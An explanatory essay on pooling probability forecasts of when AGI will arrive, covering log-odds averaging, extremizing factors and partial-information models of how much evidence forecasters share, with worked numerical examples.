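# Whether to extremize pooled AGI forecasts when forecasters share their evidence

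## Pooled AGI date forecasts and what extremizing does to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of human mental work about as well as people do. A forecast of when it will arrive gives probabilities for dates, such as 20% that AGI exists by the end of 2030 and 55% by the end of 2050. Forecasters disagree a good deal, so the organisations that publish such forecasts generally combine many people's answers into one, which is called pooling. Extremizing moves the pooled probability further from a starting point, usually 50%, so that 70% might become 80% and 30% might become 20%.

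The usual argument for extremizing is that people with different evidence know more jointly than any one of them knows alone, and averaging their answers leaves out the extra knowledge. The argument doesn't hold when everyone has the same evidence, because pooling their answers then adds no knowledge. AGI forecasters often read the same essays and look at the same trend charts, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them.

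### Who forecasts AGI, and in what form

The largest groups are the users of forecasting platforms. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast, about 1,900 people have answered a question about the date of the first general AI system, and their pooled median is November 2030. Each user draws a curve over the possible dates by combining up to five humps of adjustable weight. The area under the curve to the left of any date is that user's probability that AGI will have arrived by then. Each curve therefore gives probabilities for many yes-or-no questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2028, by 2030 or by 2040, and anyone can pool the users' answers to each question separately.

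*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of an invited panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens at all. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 80% times one half, or about 40%, so it is a mistake to quote 2050 as the panel's even-odds date. The 40% is approximate because medians of two separate answers do not multiply exactly.

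Modelling groups write explicit equations for AI progress and then adjust the output by judgement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. People inside AI companies tend to give less precise forecasts. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, puts AGI two to three years away. Anyone who wants to pool a remark like that must supply a probability, because none is attached.

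These groups are not all forecasting the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The wording matters. On Metaculus, the median for a question about a "weakly general" system is September 2027, three years earlier than for the stricter question. If two forecasters differ because they have different events in mind, we can't learn anything about their evidence from the gap between their forecasts, and no pooling rule can correct the mismatch.

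### Three ways to pool, on one set of forecasts

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by their number. The median is the middle one when they stand in order. The log-odds average takes a little more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, p/(1−p), so that 80% is odds of 4 (four to one). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

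log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they grow without limit in either direction as the probability nears 0% or 100%. To pool forecasts, one averages the forecasters' log-odds and converts the average back to a probability. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the same answer, and many writers call the method by that name.

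The research group Epoch AI collected five judgement-based forecasts as they stood in 2022. They are now out of date, but they are convenient to practise on. One is a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts. Another is the Metaculus pool from October 2022, and a third comes from eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong contest records. The other two are the personal forecasts of Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who have both written at length on AI timelines. The pools in the lower rows weight the five forecasts equally.

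| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| Metaculus users | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| Arithmetic mean | 21.6% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| Median | 24% | 60% | 83% |
| Log-odds average | 20.7% | 53.5% | 85.6% |
| Log-odds average, extremized with d = 1.73 | 8.9% | 56.0% | 95.6% |

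For 2030 the five log-odds are −1.99, −0.90, −0.94, −1.73 and −1.15. Their average is −1.34, which corresponds to odds of 0.26 and a probability of 20.7%. The mean and the log-odds average are nearly equal for 2030 and 2050. They differ for 2100 because Cotra's 97% (odds of 32 to one) raises the log-odds average much more than the mean. Epoch AI weighted the forecasts by how much its staff trusted each one, and reported 25%, 57% and 88% for the three years. It also had to fill gaps in the data. Karnofsky, for example, had stated figures for 2060 and 2100, and Epoch AI estimated the earlier ones from a curve fitted to those two points.

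There is some dispute over which rule is best. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla (2021) recommends the log-odds average as the default, because it has a good record on resolved questions and is the only one of the three that makes the group behave like a single reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule. If everybody sees a new piece of evidence and agrees on its strength, pooling before the update gives the same number as pooling after it. He considers the median safer when a few badly calibrated outliers cannot be removed, and the mean right for models whose assumptions exclude one another.

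The dissenting post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a listener who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the log-odds average is 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and the listener thinks each is equally likely to be, then the laws of probability require 5.5%. The log-odds average makes more sense when both experts are partly right because each has some real evidence. So anyone who chooses a pooling rule is already taking a view on why the forecasters differ, even before extremizing.

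### The extremizing formula

In log-odds, extremizing is a single multiplication:

extremized log-odds = d × (average log-odds)

The number d is the extremizing factor. At d = 1 nothing changes, above 1 the pool moves away from 50%, and below 1 it moves back toward 50%, which is anti-extremizing. Take a pool of 70%. The odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the log-odds are 0.847. Multiplied by 1.73 they become 1.466, the odds become 4.33, and the probability becomes 81%. By the same arithmetic 30% falls to 19%, while 50% stays where it is. (The formula takes 50% as the starting probability, the one everyone would give before seeing any evidence; with a different starting probability, one multiplies the distance from that instead.)

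Extremizing, shown in the last row of the table, makes more difference than the choice among the three pooling rules, at least for 2030 and 2100. It lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from 21% to 9% and raises the chance by 2100 from 86% to 96%. A reader planning for early AGI would plan quite differently at 9% than at 21%, even though both figures come from the same five forecasts.

The factor of 1.73 comes from Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who studied pooling as a contest against an opponent who arranges what each expert knows to make the pooling rule do as badly as possible. They assumed, roughly, that extra experts bring diminishing returns. Under that assumption, the best factor approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) applies the result to log-odds, which was his own extension, since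 the theorem concerns estimates of quantities. The factor is therefore a hedge against not knowing how information is distributed among the experts, and a forecaster with that knowledge can do better. Commenting on Sevilla's post, Neyman expected the right amount of extremizing to shrink when experts have more information in common. He also told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data.

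Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second pool, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and was extremized. The pool it displays now is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. This median is not extremized, and it is the source of the November 2030 date for AGI.

### Two coins and two identical reports

An average of forecasts can need correcting even when each forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) cites an earlier result by Ranjan and Gneiting that when calibrated forecasts differ, their average is miscalibrated because it is too close to 50%. The paper also gives an example with two coins that covers the case where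 the forecasts agree.

A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters must estimate the probability that it is the two-headed coin. Before any flip, the probability is 1/2. Each forecaster then sees one flip, and it comes up heads. If this were repeated 800 times, with each coin drawn 400 times, the two-headed coin would show heads 400 times and the fair coin about 200 times. The two-headed coin would account for 400 of the roughly 600 heads, so both forecasters correctly report 2/3.

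The right pooled forecast depends on whether both forecasters watched the same flip, which their reports do not state. If they did, they have seen only one head between them, and the probability that the coin is two-headed is still 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, they have seen two heads. The fair coin lands heads twice in only 100 of its 400 draws, while the two-headed coin does so in all 400, so the probability is 400/500, or 4/5.

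The mean, the median and the log-odds average all give 2/3, whether the two forecasters saw separate flips or the same one. One head gives odds of 2 to 1, and two heads give 4 to 1. Since the logarithm of 4 is twice the logarithm of 2, the correct extremizing factor is 2 for separate flips and 1 for a shared flip. The all-purpose factor of 1.73 would give 77%, which is slightly below the correct 80% for separate flips and well above the correct 67% for a shared one. The difference is larger with five forecasters, because five separate heads give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, while one head seen by all five still supports only 2/3.

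Satopää and colleagues conclude that identifying the best pooled forecast requires an assumption about information overlap, the share of one forecaster's information that another forecaster also uses. In a partial-information model, forecasts differ because each person works from a different part of one pool of information. Two people who study the same articles about an election but draw on different parts of them therefore count as having different information. A common reading list is evidence of overlap, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

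The amount of overlap alone doesn't determine whether to extremize. In another of their examples, two forecasters have fully independent information, yet identical reports from them can call for extremizing or for the opposite. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, A to D. One forecaster learns whether the state is one of A and B, and the other learns whether it is one of A and C. The event has a probability of 80% in state A, 60% in B and in C, and 40% in D. If the state is A, each forecaster averages over two states and reports 70%, but together they could work out that the state is A and report 80%. Now change the probabilities to 60% in A, 80% in B and in C, and 20% in D. Both forecasters still report 70%, but the right pooled answer is now 60%. (The figures are made up to fit their set-up.)

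### Why AGI is a hard case

Anyone could find out which situation held in the coin example by repeating the draw and scoring the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened (Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* omits the minus sign), and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Lower is better on both scores as used here.

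Over many draws, a pooled forecast of 4/5 would score better than one of 2/3 if the flips were separate, and worse if the flip was shared. Extremizing when the flip was shared worsens the Brier score by about 0.018 per forecast, the same as failing to extremize when the flips were separate. Under the log score, extremizing wrongly is slightly worse (0.049) than wrongly failing to extremize (0.044). On these numbers, a pooler who doesn't know whether the flip was shared has only a weak reason to avoid extremizing.

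AGI offers no such run of draws, because it will arrive once or not at all. No question about its date has yet resolved in a way that could show whether forecasters were relying on the same evidence. Shorter-range forecasts about AI do resolve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction, and extremizing doesn't reliably fix it either. If the event happens, extremizing with d = 1.73 improves a pooled forecast of 60% by raising it to 67%, but worsens a forecast of 40% by lowering it to 33%.

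So the extremizing factor for AGI has to come from models of overlap, from other questions that did resolve, and from what can be learned about the evidence AGI forecasters use, rather than from AGI's own track record. The factor matters even for a group of two. If two calibrated forecasters both began at 50% and now both say 70% for AGI by some date, the pooled probability should be 70% if they relied on exactly the same evidence and 84% if each relied on separate evidence of the coin-flip kind.

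## How the gain from extremizing shrinks as information overlaps

Most groups of forecasters share some but not all of their evidence, so they fall between the shared flip and the separate flips in the coin example. A formula for these mixed cases starts from the problem with averaging calibrated forecasts.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Suppose one person always knows how a coin has landed and another never does. Asked for the probability of heads, the first answers 0% or 100%, and the second always answers 50%. Both are calibrated. Their average is 25% or 75%, yet the coin has landed heads every time the average is 75%. Ville Satopää uses this example in *Warning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for managers, to show why a pool needs heavy extremizing when people's information doesn't overlap.

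Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that every weighted average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious, unless the forecasts are always identical or one of them gets all the weight.

Write Y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), pᵢ for one forecaster's probability, and p̄ for the average over all the forecasters. Take the questions on which a calibrated forecaster says 70%. Y averages 0.7 on them, so Y times her forecast averages 0.7 × 0.7. The same goes for every other probability she uses, so over all questions

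average of Y × pᵢ = average of pᵢ²

If p̄ were calibrated as well, the average of Y × p̄ would equal the average of p̄². But averaging the equation above over the forecasters shows that Y × p̄ comes out, on average, at the mean of their squared forecasts. The mean of several squares is larger than the square of their mean, unless the numbers are all equal, and the difference is the variance among them. So

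average of Y × p̄ = average of p̄² + D

where D measures disagreement. It is the squared distance between each forecast and the pool, averaged over forecasters and questions.

D is zero only if the forecasters agree on every question. If they ever disagree, the pool is not calibrated, and the positive sign of D gives the direction of the error. A straight line fitted to the outcomes against the pool has a slope of 1 + D/V, where V is the variance of the pool from question to question. The slope is above 1, so outcomes vary more steeply than the pool does. In the example of the coin toss, D and V are both 1/16 and the slope is 2. Doubling the pool's distance from 50% turns 75% into 100% and 25% into 0%, which is right. (The line passes through the average outcome, so in general the pool is too close to the base rate of the questions, which need not be 50%.)

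The underconfidence also shows up in the Brier score. If the 75% were calibrated, the expected score would be 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, but the actual score is 0.0625. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proved that this gap is always 2D, here 0.125. His proof also covers forecasts of whole distributions under a family of scores that includes the usual counterpart of the Brier score for distributions, but not the log score. So if each forecaster's AGI arrival distribution has the average score it implies, the average of those distributions is too spread out by an amount that depends on how much they differ. Averaging the forecasters' dates at each percentile, instead of their probabilities at each date, gives a narrower pool, but Krüger shows that this pool is underconfident too.

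In these results, D measures disagreement across many questions, so the average forecast may need extremizing even when the forecasters agree on a particular question. In the earlier coin example, forecasters who watch separate flips disagree on a quarter of all draws, which makes D equal to 1/36. Their average therefore needs extremizing even when both see heads and agree. If they watch the same flip instead, they agree on every draw, so D is zero and their average needs no correction.

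### Squeezed errors and missing evidence

Real forecasters make random errors in judging their evidence, whereas Ranjan and Gneiting's do not, because they are calibrated. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) therefore give two separate explanations of why averages are too cautious.

Random errors near either end of the probability scale have less room on one side. If the evidence supports 90%, a forecast can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Suppose three people misjudge the log-odds by −1.5, 0 and +1.5. Their forecasts are 67%, 90% and 98%, and the mean is 85%, although the errors cancel exactly in log-odds.

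This effect can occur even when information overlaps completely, since the three forecasters could have read the same material and erred only in turning it into a number. Pooling by the median or the log-odds average removes the effect here, as both give 90%. In a large group, the median works if errors are equally likely to fall on either side. The log-odds average needs a stronger condition, that errors are symmetric in log-odds, so Baron and colleagues say only that it "arguably" escapes the problem. In the five AGI forecasts from 2022, the mean for 2100 was 82.0% and the log-odds average was 85.6%. Squeezed errors may explain some of that gap, and anyone who already uses the log-odds average has no reason to correct for them again by extremizing.

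The other explanation is missing evidence. A forecaster who has seen a few items of evidence that all point the same way knows that the rest might not, so she gives a probability closer to 50% than those items would justify if they were the only evidence. Baron and colleagues stress that this is not a bias, because it can improve her calibration. In their model, she multiplies her log-odds by a constant c below 1. Multiplying the pool's log-odds by an extremizing factor of 1/c undoes this shrinkage. If c is 0.5, the factor is 2, and if everyone has all the available evidence, c and the factor are both 1.

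They at first thought that squeezed errors were the only reason extremizing helps, and were puzzled to find that it improved the median as well. Missing evidence explains this, because it affects the mean, the median and the log-odds average alike. They then compared the mean and the median on 80 questions about world events. Among forecasters who rated themselves as more expert, the extremizing factor that gave the best Brier score was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. Among the rest, the best factors were 3.08 and 2.34. On their reading, the factor for the median reflects missing evidence alone, and the more expert forecasters need less extremizing because they are missing less evidence.

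The formula 1/c goes wrong if the forecasters are all missing the same things. If ten people have read the same half of the available evidence, each rightly shrinks toward 50% to allow for the unread half, but no one in the group can supply it. Extremizing by 1/c would give the pooled forecast the confidence of someone who had read everything. Baron and colleagues recognise that the right correction depends on the difference between what the group knows and what one member knows, and that this depends on whether members share data, but they don't model the sharing. The difference between group and individual knowledge matters a great deal for AGI, because forecasters may be far from certain about 2050 mainly because they lack evidence that nobody has yet.

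### A model of partly shared evidence

Satopää and colleagues built the Gaussian partial-information model, which treats how much each forecaster knows and how much of that knowledge others share as separate quantities.

The model begins with a pool of very many small, independent pieces of evidence. Each piece counts for or against the event by some random amount, and the event happens if the total over the whole pool is above zero. Because this total is the sum of many small independent amounts, it follows a normal distribution, which the model scales to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone who has seen none of the evidence gives the event a probability of 50%.

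Each forecaster uses a share δ of the pool. Call the sum of the pieces she uses x. The variance of x is δ, and the pieces she doesn't use have a sum with mean 0 and variance 1 − δ. Her forecast is the probability that those other pieces won't reverse the sign of the total if x is positive, or that they will if x is negative:

p = Φ( x / √(1 − δ) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, with δ = 0.1 and x = 0.5, the number in the brackets is 0.527 and the forecast is 70%.

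A forecaster who uses almost none of the pool of information always says about 50%, and one who uses all of it always knows the outcome. If she uses half of it, her forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If she uses a tenth, about two thirds of her forecasts fall between 37% and 63%.

The number inside Φ is the forecast's normal score. A forecast of 50% has a normal score of 0, 70% has a score of 0.524, 84.1% has a score of 1, and 97.7% has a score of 2. Probabilities below 50% have negative scores, so 30% has a score of −0.524. Normal scores serve much the same purpose as log-odds, though they move away from 0 more slowly as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. The model uses them because they make its formulas much simpler.

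Any two forecasters share a fraction λ of their information. If each uses 10% of the pool and λ is 0.5, they share 5% of the pool and together cover 15%.

λ refers to the information that forecasters use, which can be much less than the information they have seen. In *Warning*, Satopää discusses a livestock show of 1906, at which nearly 800 people guessed the weight of a slaughtered ox. Their average was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. His explanation for why the average needed no extremizing is that everyone had the same access to the ox and so used the same information. But Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, treat a very similar case differently. There, 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. All of them saw the same pictures, yet the paper allows each student to have used different parts of a picture, and a partial-information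 model predicted the weights better than standard averages did. The photographs seem the better guide to AGI forecasting, so a shared reading list can go with a λ well below 1.

The group's best possible forecast is the one an ideal forecaster would make after seeing every piece of evidence that any member used and counting each piece once. That forecaster would still lack the evidence in the pool that no member used. Someone who pools the forecasts has less information, because she sees only the reported probabilities. When two forecasters both say 70%, she can't tell whether the favourable evidence was in the pieces they share, and so reached her twice, or in the pieces that only one of them used.

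The difference is substantial even for two forecasters. When each has a tenth of the pool and λ = 0.5, the ideal forecaster is more extreme than the average on about 71% of questions. On the rest she is less extreme or on the other side of 50%. A pooler can't tell from the reports which questions are which, so she has to extremize them all by the same factor.

### From overlap to an extremizing factor

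Suppose N forecasters each use a share δ of the pool of information, and every pair has the same overlap λ. A pooler who knows δ can recover each forecaster's sum x by multiplying the normal score of the forecast by √(1 − δ). She then averages these sums to get x̄ and must work out what x̄ implies about the total over the whole pool.

Each x has a variance of δ, and each pair has a covariance of λδ, which is the size of the part the two forecasters share. The variance of x̄ is therefore δ × (1 + (N − 1)λ) / N. The covariance of x̄ with the total is δ, since each x is a part of the total and the rest of the total is independent of it. The best estimate of the total is x̄ multiplied by the covariance and divided by the variance. Dividing one by the other gives the multiplier

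γ = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1)

γ can be read as an effective number of forecasters. With no overlap, ten forecasters count as ten. With complete overlap they count as one.

The estimate γx̄ accounts for γδ of the total's variance and leaves 1 − γδ unexplained. The pooled probability is then Φ( γx̄ / √(1 − γδ) ), by the same reasoning as for a single forecaster. Writing x̄ in terms of the normal scores again gives the extremizing factor:

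pooled normal score = [ γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ) ] × (average normal score)

The factor has two parts. Multiplying by γ accounts for the evidence that the group's members don't share. The ratio of square roots increases the factor further, because the group as a whole uses more of the pool than one member does.

Suppose ten forecasters use a tenth of the pool each, their average normal score is 0.524, and the pool before extremizing is therefore 70%. With λ = 0.5, γ is 10/5.5, or 1.82. The square roots are √0.9 and √0.818, so the factor is 1.82 × 0.949 / 0.905, or 1.91. The normal score rises from 0.524 to 1.00, which corresponds to 84.1%. Other amounts of overlap give very different answers:

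| Overlap λ | Effective number of forecasters γ | Extremizing factor | A pool of 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 4.23 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 84.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 71.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

If there were no overlap, the factor would be infinite, because the ten separate tenths would make up the whole pool and the group would know the outcome. The factor is below 2 at λ = 0.5, and extremizing adds less than two percentage points at λ = 0.9.

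These factors multiply normal scores, while d multiplies log-odds, but the two are close for moderate changes. For example, moving from 70% to 84.1% takes a factor of 1.91 in normal scores and 1.97 in log-odds. For these ten forecasters, the model gives the same answer as the all-purpose d of 1.73 when λ is about 0.57. A pooler who applies 1.73 to such a group therefore in effect assumes that any two members share a little over half of their information.

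The top row of the table needs some caution, because ten poorly informed people with little in common will rarely lean far in the same direction. Under the model, their average is at least 70% or at most 30% on only about one question in 340 if λ is 0.2, compared with about one in nine if λ is 1. A pooled forecast of 70% from such a group is therefore some evidence that the overlap is higher than 0.2, or that each member knows more than a tenth.

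The share δ also matters, though less than λ when δ is small. With ten forecasters and λ = 0.5, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 83.1% if δ is 0.01, 84.1% if δ is 0.1, 88.2% if δ is 0.3 and 98.7% if δ is 0.5. Much of what will decide the date of AGI hasn't happened yet, which is a reason to think δ is small and the factor is close to γ. Similarly, Baron and colleagues expect questions to need less extremizing when they have more of what they call irreducible uncertainty, the part that no available information could remove.

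A pooler who knows nothing about the overlap can average over the possibilities. Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework*, did this for two forecasters who each use half the pool, and applied the result to forecasts of 60% and 80%. The arithmetic mean is 70.0%, and averaging the normal scores gives 70.8%, which is the model's answer as overlap becomes complete. Assuming λ = 0.5 gives 81.4%. If every value of λ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the answer is 83.3%. Adding the log-odds, as one would for two separate coin flips, gives 85.7%. Ernst and colleagues think the choice within this range depends on the forecasting problem, and mathematics alone can't settle it. Treating all overlaps as equally likely is a strong assumption, and for people known to read the same material it puts too much weight on low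 values of λ.

### Why a larger crowd does not make up for overlap

One might hope that a crowd as large as the 1,900 or so people behind the Metaculus date for AGI would bring in a lot of private evidence even if each pair overlaps heavily. The formula for γ shows how little they add. Dividing its top and bottom by N gives

γ = 1 / ( λ + (1 − λ)/N )

As N grows, (1 − λ)/N goes to zero and γ approaches 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, a crowd of any size counts as at most two independent forecasters, and the 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus would count as just under two. With λ = 0.9, the limit is 1.11.

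The next table shows what happens to a pool of 70% as the crowd grows, again with δ = 0.1:

| Number of forecasters | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.8% | 76.2% | 71.0% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 84.1% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 86.4% | 72.1% |
| No limit | 99.98% | 86.7% | 72.1% |

At λ = 0.5, going from two forecasters to ten adds about eight points, and going from ten to an unlimited number adds fewer than three. At λ = 0.9, even an unlimited crowd gets only two points above the plain average. To justify stronger extremizing, a forecasting organisation would need to recruit people who use different evidence, because adding more people who use the same evidence would make almost no difference.

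This is because the shared part of each forecaster's information limits γ. Adding people averages out their private pieces but leaves the shared pieces as they were, so in a large crowd x̄ depends almost entirely on what everybody has in common. The formula can still overstate the gain, because it treats the private pieces as real evidence about the event. If forecasters differ only through random slips in judgement, a larger crowd makes the average steadier but adds no evidence, and the gain from extremizing a log-odds average disappears.

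Clemen and Winkler (1985) had found the same kind of limit three decades earlier, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed that a set of sources whose estimates have correlated errors is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent sources. With positive dependence, the value of each extra source can fall very fast.

(Satopää and colleagues state a minimum for λ that would rule out a crowd of 100 with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. For more than two forecasters that minimum is too strict. If each person uses a tenth of the pool, drawn at random and independently of the others, any two of them share about a tenth of their information, however many people there are.)

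### The assumptions behind the formula

In the model, each forecaster reports exactly the probability that her evidence supports, so she is calibrated by definition. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues cite weather forecasters, tournament bridge players and bookmakers as real groups that researchers have found to be calibrated. These groups learn quickly and often whether they were right, but AGI forecasters get no such feedback on arrival dates. If AGI forecasters are overconfident, the formula will make the pool even more overconfident. Baron and colleagues found groups whose best factor was below 1, presumably because their forecasts were already too extreme.

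The model also assumes that all forecasters interpret evidence in the same way. Two forecasters who use the same evidence must report the same probability, so in the model every difference between forecasts comes from a difference in information. The five AGI forecasts from 2022 ranged from 12% to 29% for 2030. If λ were 1 they would have been identical, so either these forecasters used different evidence or they interpreted the same evidence differently. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues mention that each forecaster could have her own probability model, but they leave this out because in practice nobody could find out the details. This omission matters for AGI, where people who agree about the trend in computing power can still disagree about what it implies. Estimating λ from the spread of the forecasts, as Satopää and colleagues do, does not separate differences in evidence from differences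 in interpretation.

Anyone pooling AGI forecasts more or less has to make the simplifying assumption that all forecasters have equal shares of the information and all pairs overlap equally. A more general version of the model allows a different share for each forecaster and a different overlap for each pair, but fitting it requires forecasts from the same people on several related questions. For a single event, Satopää and colleagues use the symmetric version, which beat plain averages on superforecasters' predictions. The symmetric version fits badly when one person's work underlies the others'. If a modeller has used everything a second forecaster used and more, the right pool is the modeller's own forecast, which may be less extreme than the average of the two.

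The starting probability is 50% because the event happens if the total is above zero. With another threshold t, it is 1 − Φ(t). A forecaster who started at 50% and had one tenth of the relevant information should almost never give a forecast as low as 12% for 2030, which would be about 3.5 standard deviations out. The forecasters must therefore have either a much larger share of the information or a starting probability for 2030 well below 50%. The lower starting probability is the more natural explanation, since the date was only eight years away. A pooled forecast of 21% may then be close to the starting probability or even above it, and multiplying its distance from 50% could move it in the wrong direction.

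In the symmetric model, the factor is at least 1 for any N, δ and λ. Since λ is at most 1, γ is at least 1. This makes 1 − γδ no larger than 1 − δ, so the ratio of square roots is at least 1 as well. For two or more forecasters who have any information at all, the factor equals 1 only when the overlap is complete. Because a high λ alone can't bring the factor below 1, anyone who thinks a pool of AGI forecasts should move back toward its starting point must reject at least one of the model's assumptions.

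## When shared evidence calls for a forecast less extreme than the average

In the symmetric partial-information model, the pooled forecast is never closer to 50% than the average is. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which the right pooled forecast is sometimes less extreme than the average. The model distinguishes between the starting probability that everybody knows, each expert's private evidence, and evidence that all the experts have seen but the pooler hasn't.

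### Counting the starting probability once

Suppose a lender wants the probability that the next borrower will default. Nobody knows the default rate for this kind of loan, and before seeing any records everyone considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The starting probability is therefore 50%. Two experts then look at the records of two past borrowers each. For someone who starts with this belief, Bayes' rule reduces to a simple formula:

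probability of default = (1 + defaults seen) / (2 + records seen)

An expert who has seen two defaults says 3/4, an expert who has seen one says 1/2, and an expert who has seen none says 1/4. The starting belief works like two extra records, one of a default and one of a repaid loan.

If both experts say 3/4 and they looked at different borrowers, they have seen four defaults in four records between them. The pooled forecast should be 5/6, or 83.3%, but the average is only 75%. Each expert gives the starting belief half the weight (two records' worth out of four), and averaging keeps it at half. Someone who had read all four records would give it a third (two out of six). Extremizing removes the excess weight. When all the evidence is private, the correct pool in this example is always 4/3 times as far from 50% as the average is.

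The correction shrinks as the experts learn more. If k experts each see n separate records, the factor is k(n + 2)/(kn + 2). For two experts, it falls from 1.33 with two records each to 1.05 with twenty, because well-informed experts put little weight on the starting belief. In the partial-information model, the factor rises as forecasters learn more, because the whole pool of information determines the outcome. Loan records can show only the default rate. They all measure the same rate, so they partly repeat one another even when no two experts have seen the same borrower.

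### When the experts share a record

Now suppose each expert sees one private record and one that they share, so together they have three records instead of four. If both say 3/4, all three borrowers defaulted, and the pooled forecast should be 4/5, or 80%. That is still more extreme than the 75% average, but by less than before.

If one expert says 3/4 and the other says 1/2, the pooler can work out all three records. The expert who said 3/4 saw two defaults, so the shared borrower defaulted. The other expert saw only that default, so her private borrower repaid. Two defaults in three records give a correct pooled forecast of 3/5, or 60%, which is anti-extremized because it is closer to 50% than the average of 62.5% is.

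| Reports | Average | Correct pool, all records private | Correct pool, one record shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 3/4 | 75% | 83.3% | 80% |
| 3/4 and 1/2 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 60% |

A different pooling rule wouldn't avoid the problem. The log-odds average of 3/4 and 1/2 is 63.4%, which is also too high.

When the experts share a record, the average divides its weight among the pieces of evidence like this:

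| | Weight in the average | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief of 50% | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Shared record | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Each private record | 1/8 | 1/5 |

The average gives too much weight to the starting belief, which keeps the pooled forecast near 50%, and to the shared record, which pulls the forecast toward whatever that record supports. When the reports are 3/4 and 1/2, the private records cancel out, so only the shared record moves the forecast away from 50%. The average gives that record a weight of 1/4 instead of the correct 1/5.

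A larger group can make the overshoot worse. Suppose ten experts have all seen the same default and each has also seen one private record. Five say 3/4 and five say 1/2, so the average is still 62.5%. Together they have seen six defaults in eleven records, so the correct pooled forecast is 7/13, or 54%. As an evenly split group grows, the correct pooled forecast approaches 50% while the average stays at 62.5%.

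As with the two coin flips, the pooler can't tell from the reports whether the experts share evidence. If she thinks beforehand that "all private" and "one shared" are equally likely, she should pool the two reports to 63.6%. That is so close to the average that she might as well use the average unadjusted.

### Why the symmetric partial-information model can't do this

Ranjan and Gneiting's result still holds for the experts who share a record. Their average is too cautious overall, though it is too extreme for some pairs of reports. Half the time they both say 3/4 or both say 1/4, and the pool should be more extreme than the average. A sixth of the time they both say 1/2, and the average is right. In the remaining third of cases, exactly one of them says 1/2, and the pool should be less extreme than the average. The best single factor to apply to every pair of reports is 8/7, or about 1.14.

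So sharing evidence by itself justifies moving a pooled forecast back toward the starting probability only for particular sets of reports, which the pooler has to be able to recognise. She can do that with the loans because, when the reports disagree, she can infer that the private records conflict and that the average leans the way it does because of the shared record.

In the symmetric partial-information model, the gap between two forecasters' sums of evidence carries no information about how much of their average comes from shared evidence. The gap is the difference between their sums of private evidence. When those sums follow normal distributions with equal variance, their difference is independent of both their total and the shared evidence. For example, forecasts of 85% and 50% have the same average normal score as two forecasts of 70%. If each forecaster uses a tenth of the information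 and shares half of that with the other, the model pools either pair to 76%, because it multiplies the average normal score by the same factor in both cases.

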